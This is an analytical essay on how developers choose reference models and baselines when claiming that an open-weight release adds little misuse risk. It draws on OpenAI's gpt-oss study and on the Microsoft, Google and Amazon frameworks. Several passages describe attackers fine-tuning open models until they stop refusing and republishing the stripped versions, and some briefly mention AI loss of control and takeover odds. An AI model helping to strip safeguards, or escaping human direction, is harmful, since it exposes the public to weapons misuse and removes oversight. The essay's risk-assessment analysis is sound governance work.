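# Choosing the reference model for marginal-risk claims about open-weight releases

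## Marginal risk and the reference model

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to any input. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, is available only through a service, such as an app or a programming interface, that the developer or a partner operates. The operator can enforce safeguards, meaning refusals, filters, monitoring and rules about who gets access. People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong because most such releases leave out the training code and data.

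A developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't undo a release, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call release one-directional in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a file down, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, count as a real obstacle for casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can upload it elsewhere. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Open-weight models are also hard to repair. The developer can only publish a better version and hope that people switch, whereas the operator of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once. A malicious user can also fine-tune an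 open-weight model (train it a little further on examples of their own) until it stops refusing, and the developer will probably never find out.

So the developer has to decide in advance, and testing seldom settles the matter. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Developers therefore tend to defend the narrower claim that people can already use something else to do whatever the new model can do. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) uses comparisons with existing open and closed models as part of the case for publishing gpt-oss, the company's first open-weight release since 2019. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*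 (2026) gives a similar account of the Inkling models, which the company judged unlikely to add materially to the risk from open-weight models already in circulation.

If an attacker can already download an equally useful model, withholding another one protects nobody. That reasoning is sound, but it depends entirely on the choice of reference model, and the developer makes that choice.

### Where the argument comes from

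Stanford HAI's policy brief *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) asked how far open models raise risk relative to closed models, or to older technologies such as search engines. Two months later, 25 researchers with the same lead authors turned that question into a six-step framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). They were responding to many published warnings that open models would help fraudsters, hackers and bioterrorists, which rarely made clear what the models were being compared with. Spear-phishing, which is fraudulent email tailored to its victim, shows how the six steps work.

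1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, who would attempt it, and with what resources. A lone fraudster and a state agency would phish differently.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Criminals already send such emails.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models, such as spam filters and laws against fraud.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Filters can catch a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it, so what counts is the harm that gets past them and would not have happened before.
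5. Ask how easily society can defend against whatever is new. Defenders adapt, and they can use the models too.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how quickly the cost of running a model will fall.

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six, taken alone, showed that open models had increased the risk, though they did not conclude that the studies were wrong. They also analyzed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models as well. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could tune an open image model to depict a specific person, and many such models ran on a laptop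 or even a phone.

A finding of low marginal risk goes out of date as models and defences change, and the cybersecurity finding applied to early 2024. By late October 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert was describing a run of critical vulnerability disclosures as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, though he is otherwise fairly relaxed about open models in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026).

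The framework is also less restrictive than its later use might suggest. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparison with the status quo or with "other (possibly hypothetical) baselines", and do not rank the options. They say the framework alone is not enough to decide whether to release a model, since it does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

The 2024 framework covers open models as a class, so its second and third steps describe a world without them. But a developer in 2026 is asking about one more open-weight model in a world that already has many. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had already addressed this question in its July 2024 report on open weights. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk exceeded those posed by closed models and by other technologies, and came from future releases over and above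 the weights already out. The agency also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

The burden of proof has also shifted to developers. Kapoor and colleagues used six steps to check claims that open models are dangerous. A developer's claim that its release adds little risk needs the same six steps, and naming a comparable model that is already out completes part of the second.

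### Baselines and reference models

Marginal risk is the risk with the release minus the risk without it, for a given kind of actor and a given capability domain (an area of possible severe harm, such as biology or cybersecurity, that evaluators assess separately). A model that explains laboratory basics may help a novice a lot but adds little for a trained virologist. Zhang proposes describing actors by six attributes before testing: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the domain, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. However, one kind of actor can increase what another can do. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish the result, and people who couldn't have removed the safeguards themselves can then download the unsafe version.

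The second term in the subtraction is hard to establish because nobody can observe the world in which the release did not happen, so someone has to describe it. That description is the baseline. It covers the whole situation a release is compared with, including the tools, information and AI models assumed to be available. A reference model is the particular existing model in the baseline that a developer cites as already comparable. A developer who cites it assumes that the relevant actor could get hold of the model and that nothing else in the baseline changes the answer. Some developers track several candidates at once, as Meta does with what it calls its reference class.

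Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), list four kinds of baseline in use:

- human performance on the same tasks;
- the state of the world at some past date, for example with only the models available in 2023;
- the developer's own earlier model;
- a competitor's model.

Only the last two name a reference model. Human performance is a standard of comparison but not a model, and a past date covers everything that existed at the time, possibly including dozens of models. The choice matters because developers mostly cannot measure absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and the evidence about them is thin, so developers can often report only a difference in risk, which depends on the baseline they choose.

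Comparing a model's risk with that of competitors' models is an unusual way to set a safety standard. Regulators in other industries do use relative standards, such as the principle in European transport rules that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its precautions because a rival has killed more passengers. Yet of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025, they found at least six that referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

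### One model, three answers

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of reference can affect a marginal-risk claim. Suppose a developer's new open-weight model scores 62 out of 100 on a test of hazardous biological knowledge. People using only web search score 30, the strongest open-weight model already published scores 58, and a closed model scores 75 when its developer tests it with its safeguards switched off.

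| Compared with | Score | Claimed increase |
|---|---|---|
| People with web search alone | 30 | 32 points |
| Strongest existing open-weight model | 58 | 4 points |
| Safeguarded closed model | 75 | none (13 points lower) |

All three rows are arithmetically correct. A press release could use any one of them, and readers would get very different ideas of the release depending on which row they saw.

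Comparison with the closed model makes the release's marginal risk look smallest, but it is also the most doubtful comparison. The closed model's score of 75 measures what it knows, and a malicious customer may not be able to get that knowledge because the service refuses some requests, filters content and monitors use. The right baseline would be 75 if those safeguards failed completely and 30, the score for web search, if they worked perfectly. The actual baseline lies between the two and depends on how well the safeguards hold up, which is why Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is safe and ask for evidence about its defences. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research that puts open-weight models consistently 6 to 12 months behind the closed frontier, so a developer free to choose a closed model for comparison will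 usually find one that scores higher.

The gpt-oss release is a mild, real example of the same split. OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, OpenAI's own closed model. OpenAI also found that gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities relative to existing open-weight models, though without moving the frontier much. The two comparisons give slightly different answers, and OpenAI was right to publish both.

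Even if everyone agrees that 58 is the right reference, a four-point difference on a test doesn't measure the difference in risk. The four points might come from a few extra facts that any textbook contains, or from the one troubleshooting step where amateurs get stuck, and the total score would be the same either way. The tested skill is also only part of an attack. Lambert describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it. An attacker would still have to plant the page and get victims to visit it. A higher score therefore lowers one barrier but may not lower the others.

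A release can also increase risk when the new model scores the same as the reference model. Williams and colleagues set out conditions under which a second risky model would leave total misuse unchanged. They wrote them for companies thinking of relaxing safeguards, but the conditions also apply to publishing weights. Bad actors must know about the existing model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from the two models together that one alone does not offer. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely to hold, since models often have complementary strengths. Thinking Machines accepted a version of this point for Inkling, calling a finding of no advance in dangerous capability "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether the model's handling of images and audio, its ease of customisation or its accessibility would make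 harmful abilities easier to use.

### How candidates differ

The invented example had one open-weight model to cite. In practice there are many, and they differ in at least five ways that affect whether citing one is fair.

Release date matters because a model that came out last week has had little time to spread, and one that a rival has only announced is not available to anyone. Some licences forbid certain uses or users, which constrains a law-abiding company far more than a criminal. Accessibility covers the hardware and skill needed to use a model, and the largest open-weight models need computing power that few individuals have. The hosting country affects which government can order a service or download page offline, and who can reach it in the meantime. The capability domain matters because two models can score the same on general benchmarks but differ widely in biology.

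People disagree about which references a developer may cite. Some compare each release with the strongest model already available, reasoning that a determined attacker would use that model. Others fix the baseline at a point before recent AI, so that many small increases in risk cannot add up unnoticed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* gives these two baselines their usual names, post-AI and pre-AI. Others take a middle position and accept existing models as references only if they meet conditions set in advance.

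## The case for comparing with the strongest model already available

Whether or not a developer publishes a model's weights, the models that other companies have already published will remain available, as will search engines and textbooks. Supporters of the post-AI baseline therefore compare the release with the world as it would actually be without it, including every other model. A comparison with a world that has no AI models may be interesting, but the developer cannot bring that world back by withholding the weights.

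### The argument and its premises

If an attacker uses the most useful tool available, a new model helps only to the extent that it beats the best tool the attacker already had. If the best existing tool has usefulness c and the new model has usefulness n, the release adds max(c, n) − c. If test scores could stand in for usefulness, the new model in the earlier example would add 62 − 58 = 4. Models that scored 55 would add nothing, however many were released.

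The comparison has to be with the strongest model available, because a developer that compared its release with an average model, or with its own previous model, would treat some capabilities that attackers already have as new.

Ordinary users benefit from having several models of similar ability, since one may run on cheaper hardware and another may handle Portuguese better. Microsoft argues that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. Withholding a new model that offers attackers nothing extra therefore deprives these users of benefits without protecting anyone.

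The claim that withholding prevents no harm needs all of the following to be true:

1. The attacker can get the existing model now and will still be able to get it later.
2. The existing model is at least as useful as the new one for the harmful task, after the attacker has modified each of them and connected whatever tools help.
3. An attacker who couldn't have the new model would know about the existing one and switch to it.
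4. The two models together are no more useful than the better one alone.
5. The harm comes from somebody choosing a tool and using it.

Condition 5 limits the argument to misuse. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people using it, and a second such chatbot adds to the total even if it is no worse than the first. The argument also excludes loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. Williams and colleagues point out that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of this, two could double that chance. An attacker's ability to choose another tool makes no difference in either case.

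To justify publishing a model, the developer has to show that its release does some good that existing models don't, as well as that withholding it prevents no harm. This is hard because it is in tension with condition 2. Few people lose when the developer withholds a model that offers nothing new, but if the model is faster, cheaper or easier to customise, attackers may want those improvements too. The argument is strongest when the improvements are of little use to an attacker, such as better Portuguese, and weaker when the main improvement is that long automated tasks cost half as much.

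### What three companies' frameworks permit

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) has the most direct wording. When Microsoft judges whether a model has a dangerous capability, and at what level, it considers the help the model gives "over and above currently available tools and information, including currently available open-weights models". The February 2025 original, which Williams and colleagues quote, contained the same phrase, but Microsoft has since loosened the sentence around it. Factors outside the model, such as this comparison, informed the rating in the original and now "may also inform" it.

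The comparison has a lot of influence because it comes early in Microsoft's process. Microsoft rates each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical before applying any safeguards. A high or critical rating triggers further review and extra protections, while a low or medium rating allows deployment under the company's ordinary rules. A new model could therefore get a medium rating and skip the extra review because a comparable open-weight model is already available.

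Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) separates two questions that Microsoft combines. Google first asks whether a model has reached a "critical capability level", the point at which it could add to severe harm. For misuse, it measures that addition against a baseline without generative AI, so competitors' models don't affect whether Google's own model reaches the level. Google considers what else is available only afterwards, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, it reasons that deploying its model is less likely to increase risk materially if another company has publicly deployed a model that has reached the same level and has less effective protections.

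In a separate clause on the security of the weights, Google recommends a level of protection against theft for each critical capability level. It may lower the recommended protection if its model is not meaningfully different from "other publicly available models that have weaker security applied". "Publicly available" is broader than the open-weight category that Microsoft mentions, and seems to include closed models that anyone can sign up to use. But publishing weights removes all protection against theft, so if Google wanted to justify an open release this way, only another open-weight model would be a suitable comparison. Google may also lower the protection if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, which requires no reference model.

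Google does not apply the deployment comparison to every risk. It lists other companies' models among the factors it weighs for misuse, but not among those for models that could automate AI research or escape oversight. Given condition 5, Google is right to leave other companies' models out of the second list.

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, published in February 2025, gives the weakest support. A model crosses its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks if it helps an attacker significantly more than "other publicly available research or existing tools" do. An open-weight model is arguably an existing tool, and Williams and colleagues read the phrase as possibly including other companies' models. But Amazon's only example is internet search, and a model that adds nothing to what people can do with DeepSeek may add a great deal to what they can do with a search engine. The choice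 of comparison matters more here than at Google because it is part of the threshold itself. If "existing tools" includes rival models, a dangerous model that merely equals them never crosses Amazon's threshold or triggers the accompanying safeguards. The 2025 framework appears to be still in force, since METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included it in December 2025.

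All three companies' frameworks allow them to cite an existing model, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's also include conditional clauses about competitors. But the frameworks lack a method for making the comparison. Williams and colleagues found that companies did not explain how they would establish that another model was as capable as their own or less well protected. The best place to look for such a method is a study of one particular release.

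### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI's August 2025 study is the fullest public attempt at this comparison. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests. OpenAI objected that this tests the model as released, whereas a determined attacker would modify it first. It therefore studied how capable a skilled, well-funded attacker could make gpt-oss, and whether the modified model would exceed what existing models could do.

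The imagined attacker had machine-learning expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The last assumption is essential because an attacker who could build an equivalent model would gain little from the release. OpenAI's researchers played this attacker by taking the larger of the two gpt-oss models, training it to stop refusing, and training it further in biology and in cybersecurity with tools suited to each.

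OpenAI used DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all leading open-weight models from Chinese developers, to represent what anyone could already download. It gave this comparison more weight than it had for earlier releases because it could do little once the weights were out. It also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate how much web browsing would add to an open-weight model.

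OpenAI's closed model o3 had two roles. With its refusals removed, it gave an upper estimate of what an attacker might get out of a closed model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. It also served as a reference point for danger, because OpenAI had already judged it to be below the "High" threshold, which in biology means meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat. (The definition, as quoted by METR, measures that help against the tools available in 2021.) OpenAI could have used ChatGPT Agent instead, which it was already treating as High in biology, but showing that gpt-oss was weaker than that model would have been easier and would have meant much less.

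The biology results for the fine-tuned gpt-oss were as follows.

| Test | What it covers | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to look up | 1 point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a threat | Worse | Level with all three, within noise |
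| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why an experiment failed | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit (average) | Pathogens, virology and molecular biology | About level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

Most of the table supports OpenAI's view that gpt-oss was close to what people could already download. TroubleshootingBench is the exception, and it may be the most important of the five rows. OpenAI built the test from 52 protocols that biologists with doctorates had used in their own laboratories and that were not available online. The questions cover hands-on steps that go wrong, where an amateur working from published sources would probably get stuck. Both the fine-tuned model and the original gpt-oss beat the other open-weight models on it by a statistically significant margin, which averaging the five rows would obscure.

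Showing that a model matches existing ones also doesn't establish how capable they are. Zhang notes that on the tacit-knowledge test, the best open and closed models came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. The fine-tuned gpt-oss passed the rough expert score of 20% on the long-answer test but fell short of experts at debugging protocols, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that.

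OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful tasks and gave it tools, but did not do the same for the open-weight comparators. It acknowledged that it was therefore underestimating what they could do in the worst case. Extra training could only have raised the other models' scores, so the measured gap probably overstates the real one, which is the safer error for a release decision. When OpenAI compared the released gpt-oss, without browsing, with the other models in their released form, some open-weight model already scored at or near the same level on most of the tests.

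The study may also err in the other direction. OpenAI thought it might have underestimated the full ability of gpt-oss, since it used a fairly small training dataset and basic tools. A real attacker with a better set-up might get more out of the model. Condition 2 depends on whether they would also get more out of Kimi K2, and how much more, which can't be determined from the study.

In cybersecurity there was no open-weight comparator at all. OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, on the grounds that even the most capable models released by then were well below its High threshold. It used the ordinary public version of o3, which refused just 0.7% of the requests. That makes o3 a better reference than closed models usually are, because refusals hardly stood in a customer's way. (OpenAI could still monitor its customers and ban them.)

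The main tests were five simulated networks and a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. Extra training raised the score on professional-level challenges by an amount within the margin of error, and no other method of drawing out the model's ability added more than four percentage points. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. When both models score zero, the result is reassuring only because neither could do the task, and the comparison adds nothing.

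OpenAI said that these findings, a slight increase in biology but no major advance, contributed to its decision to publish. In the version that appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2026, OpenAI instead wrote that the results led it to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". That is a bolder claim, because the study measured test scores, not harm. OpenAI lists as a limitation that models with equal scores may differ in other ways that matter, such as how easy they are to fine-tune or how often they make things up.

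The study doesn't quite fit the argument it is usually cited for, which in its pure form says that withholding a model prevents no harm if an equally useful one is already available. OpenAI found a small increase in biology, so c was slightly lower than n, and publishing could only be justified if the benefits outweighed that increase. The study did not measure the benefits, but it is good evidence that the increase was small. OpenAI also warned that developers should look at absolute risk as well, because many small increases can add up.

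These are also 2025 models, and the comparison was becoming outdated before OpenAI published it. SecureBio did not test Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking because both came out after it finished its analysis. A developer releasing a model in late 2026 could use OpenAI's method but would need new reference models, and could not assume that they would all score zero on a simulated network.

### Ergo and Mistral Large 4

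Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo, a large open-weight model, on 1 December with a benchmark table comparing it to seven other open-weight models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3 and Mistral Large 4. The tests cover coding, science and professional work. None of them measures help with weapons or cyberattacks, so the table does not provide a reference model for safety.

The scores are still relevant to cyber risk. On Amazon's own software-engineering test, Ergo solved 65.4% of tasks and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best of the rivals, solved 58.6%. On a test of very long tasks, the figures were 20.5% and 13.1%. In 2025 OpenAI found that gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early, and seldom for reasons specific to cybersecurity. A model that is better at long software tasks may therefore also be better at attacks, even without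 training aimed at them. Amazon also advertises that Ergo finishes tasks 50% faster than Kimi K3.1 Pro at about 10% lower cost, an improvement that attackers could use as well as customers. Finding out whether Ergo adds to cyber risk would take a direct test, with Kimi K3.1 Pro as the obvious reference model.

When Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in late October 2026, it reported a score of 51% on an index that measures how well a model finds, reproduces and patches software vulnerabilities. Mistral presented the result as good news for defenders, but finding and reproducing vulnerabilities is useful to attackers too. On the same chart, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open-weight model, scored 57%. Mistral could have used that figure to make a post-AI argument that attackers could already download something better. That claim does not appear on the chart, and one index would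 not be enough to establish it.

Mistral's explicit safety evidence was that the model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, the highest rate among the open models the company measured. Kimi K3 refused 94% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 51%. OpenAI had criticised this kind of evidence a year earlier. A high refusal rate probably deters casual misuse, but the capability chart is better evidence for the counterfactual argument.

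Mistral opened a preview of the model through its own service on 6 October and promised the weights for the end of the month. In between, it trained the model for about three more weeks, and the score on a test of command-line tasks rose from 28% to 41%. A safety comparison based on the preview would therefore have described a noticeably weaker model than the one people eventually downloaded.

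## The case for a fixed baseline without recent AI

Amazon could cite Kimi K3.1 Pro as the reference model for Ergo, and whoever publishes the next large open-weight model could cite Ergo. Each comparison might accurately show a small increase in risk, but neither would show how much more an attacker can do now than before any of these models existed. People who favour a fixed baseline think developers should report that figure too.

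In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), Michael Chen and Jide Alaga distinguished pre-AI baselines, such as a world with only the technology of 2023, from post-AI baselines. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline applied. The ambiguity matters because "this model gives attackers no significant help" is a much stronger claim when the model is compared with 2023 technology than with last month's.

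Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state which baseline they use, be more open about risk factors, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Developers could state their baseline in one sentence, but reducing aggregate risk is much harder because it depends on what every developer has released, which no company controls.

### Which baseline companies use

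The same choice appears under other names in the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under what it calls a static standard, a developer sets its risk thresholds at one date and never adjusts them, whatever other companies do. Under a marginal approach, the developer considers what its model adds to what is already possible. (Subtracting a 2021 baseline also gives a marginal risk, so "moving" would be a clearer name for the second approach.)

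Several companies combine a fixed baseline with an allowance for other developers' models. In mid-2025 Anthropic measured a model's risk before safeguards against a fixed 2023 baseline, but it could reconsider which safeguards it required if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) combines a 2021 baseline for the High threshold in biology with a similar clause about competitors. Google's two-stage process is also a mix. Microsoft counts current open-weight models from the start, as Meta did before it moved towards a baseline without AI in 2026.

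Even fixed baselines differ depending on the date chosen. Nobody had ChatGPT in 2021, but by the end of 2023 people could use GPT-4 and download Llama 2. A developer that measures against late 2023 leaves out whatever risk those models had already added.

The competitor clauses are fairly recent. Williams and colleagues found that Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, let it loosen its restrictions because of another developer only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic adopted a broader clause in October 2024, Google added one in February 2025 and OpenAI followed in April. Google dropped its most explicit wording that September but kept other references to competitors. Chen and Alaga therefore had good reason in 2025 to worry about a drift towards post-AI baselines.

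### How small increases add up

Suppose each new open-weight model raises the risk of a serious attack by 5% compared with the one before. If the risk starts at 100, it is 100 × 1.05ⁿ after n releases.

| Release | Risk | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 110 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 128 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 163 | 5% | 63% |
| 15 | 208 | 5% | 108% |

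Every release in the table would pass a rule that allows increases of up to 5% over the reference model, but the second release would fail if the increase were measured from the starting point instead.

The calculation assumes that each release becomes the next one's reference. If all ten developers had stayed within 5% of the original risk, the total would have stayed at about 105, provided that the five conditions for the post-AI argument held. The example also assumes that defences do not change and that every model is slightly more dangerous than the last, whereas many real releases would add nothing and a few might add a lot. But a 5% increase is hard to detect. Some of the differences in the gpt-oss study were within noise, and ten developers could honestly report "no clear difference" while the total rose by 63%.

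Percentages also hide the size of the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, so developers should state increases in absolute terms. The first release would add five deaths a year if the 100 in the table stood for 100 expected deaths a year, and 5,000 if it stood for 100,000.

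None of this makes the post-AI comparison wrong. The ten absolute increases add up to the total rise of 63, so anyone who had all ten could work out the pre-AI figure. But developers use different tests and assume different attackers, some publish nothing, and nobody is responsible for adding up the results. A developer that measures against a fixed baseline can estimate the running total from its own tests.

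The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, says that companies or regulators must set a stable level of tolerable risk before using marginal risk, to avoid a "boiling frog" scenario in which many minor increases in risk lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. Aviation has limits of this kind. Under a US rule cited by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour, regardless of how unsafe other aircraft are.

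The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the warning that increases in risk can add up even when each looks acceptable, but its section on open-weight models no longer makes a stable threshold a precondition. The 2025 version is more useful, because developers can't determine when to stop from a warning about accumulation. They can't determine it from a fixed baseline either, unless someone also limits how far risk may rise above that baseline.

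*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a more categorical objection. It says that permission for an open-weight release should never depend on a comparison with the previous one, because that is a "slippery slope". But it accepts that comparing a new model with other available models can be valuable for assessing marginal risk.

Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends in capability have changed the appropriate threshold for release. But part of their framework uses a moving reference, because the amount of testing depends on how a model compares with the best closed models. Releases well below that frontier need only simplified evaluation. As the frontier advances, a model with the same abilities can drop from the strictest tier to the lightest without becoming any less dangerous. Their fixed "red lines",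 which mark unacceptable outcomes, should limit this drift if developers enforce them.

### When one careless developer moves the baseline

Risk can also rise in a single jump. Suppose nine developers have kept their models' risk at 105, and a tenth publishes a model at 150 without testing it. Under a post-AI baseline, the other nine can now go up to 150 and report no increase. Williams and colleagues describe this as a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible developer sets the standard for the industry and others lower their safeguards to stay competitive.

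Supporters of the post-AI baseline would reply that the tenth developer did the damage and the other nine add nothing, which is right for misuse as long as the five conditions hold. But the next round of 5% increases starts from 150. Developers may also anticipate the jump. If each one counts the models it expects from rivals, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns. Anthropic's 2025 clause applied even to a competitor "on track to imminently pass" a threshold, so companies have considered acting on such expectations. With a fixed baseline, a careless release by one company doesn't change the result for any other.

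Williams and colleagues offer an analogy from liability law. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that the worker would have developed cancer anyway, so each mine has a marginal effect of zero. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. The analogy suits harms with several sufficient causes, but it concerns blame, and a developer may care more about whether withholding its model would prevent any harm.

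Some recent evidence suggests that companies follow one another. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as they approach red lines, and some of them cite conditions that depend on competitors. This is consistent with a race to the bottom, but the pledges were about pausing, not publishing weights, and the companies may have had other reasons to weaken them.

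The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed baseline could put a developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that developers may be unable to maintain one without industry-wide or international standards. The disadvantage is real, although the Forum's members are the companies that would face it. It is smaller for some open-weight releases, because a developer that withholds the weights can still sell access through its own service. That alternative doesn't help a company that depends on customers who want to run models themselves. The objection is a good reason to apply a fixed baseline to all developers, but it doesn't justify abandoning the baseline.

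As one alternative, the Forum suggests that developers commit to safety standards as stringent as the current ecosystem baseline and share enough information for others to check. That would stop one company from falling below the rest, but standards could still decline at all of them together.

### An estimate of the total

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate the total. Anthropic had just said it could not rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use biological or similar weapons. Greenblatt estimated that if models above that threshold were released as open weights, they would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. This figure is an average over possible outcomes, with nothing happening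 in most years and a catastrophe in a few.

The baseline is a world without such open-weight models, where closed models have good safeguards against helping with bioweapons. Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed around 30 million people. Open-weight models would raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". Multiplying 30 million by 0.1% gives 30,000 deaths, so to reach 100,000 the increase must be about 0.3 percentage points, or some of the pandemics must be much deadlier than COVID-19. Greenblatt does expect a few extreme events to account for much of the harm. The estimate also depends heavily on how many would-be bioterrorists are at least slightly competent, and on whether one widely reported attack would inspire more, so it is best treated as an order of magnitude.

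A commenter on the post compared it with the historical record. Epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023, equivalent to about 2.4 million people in 2025. Another 100,000 deaths would be an increase of only about 4%, because the baseline is so large.

Suppose two developers publish equally capable models above the threshold, and Greenblatt's figure is right. Against a post-AI baseline, the first release accounts for all 100,000 deaths and the second for none. If ten developers reach the same point in small steps, each accounts for about 10,000 on average. Against a baseline without such models, every release at that level is assigned the full 100,000, which is the right total. If ten developers each reported that figure, they would be describing the same 100,000 deaths, so the figures should not be added together.

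Greenblatt does not conclude that people should campaign against such releases. Greenblatt values the expected deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the everyday benefits of open weights are that large. But open-weight models also help outside researchers work on AI safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and thinks these effects probably reduce it enough to outweigh the deaths. This conclusion depends on more than the estimate of total harm, so someone who accepted the estimate of 100,000 deaths but thought a takeover very unlikely should reach the opposite one.

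### Measuring against a year that no longer exists

The world of 2021 or 2023 gets harder to reconstruct every year. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. If laboratory equipment gets cheaper, a comparison with 2021 may wrongly attribute the resulting increase in risk to a new model. Defences change as well, and the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* notes that greater resilience in society could keep marginal risk low even as models improve.

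A better version of the fixed baseline would hold only AI constant. The baseline would then be what an attacker could do today, against today's defences, without recent models. This avoids blaming AI for the effects of cheaper equipment, but the baseline is also hypothetical. In a 2026 trial, a control group with a search engine will often see AI-written answers above the results. Researchers can block those answers, but many participants will already have learned things from chatbots, and researchers can't undo that.

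*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) instead estimates the baseline from records. It uses historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports to estimate every parameter of a risk scenario as it would be without language models. At least one expert in the relevant domain reviews each scenario in full. The method should work tolerably for common crimes such as phishing, which leave plenty of records. It is much weaker for engineered pandemics, where there are few past cases to draw on. For loss of control, there is no pre-AI baseline to estimate, because the danger comes from the AI itself.

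### Reporting both

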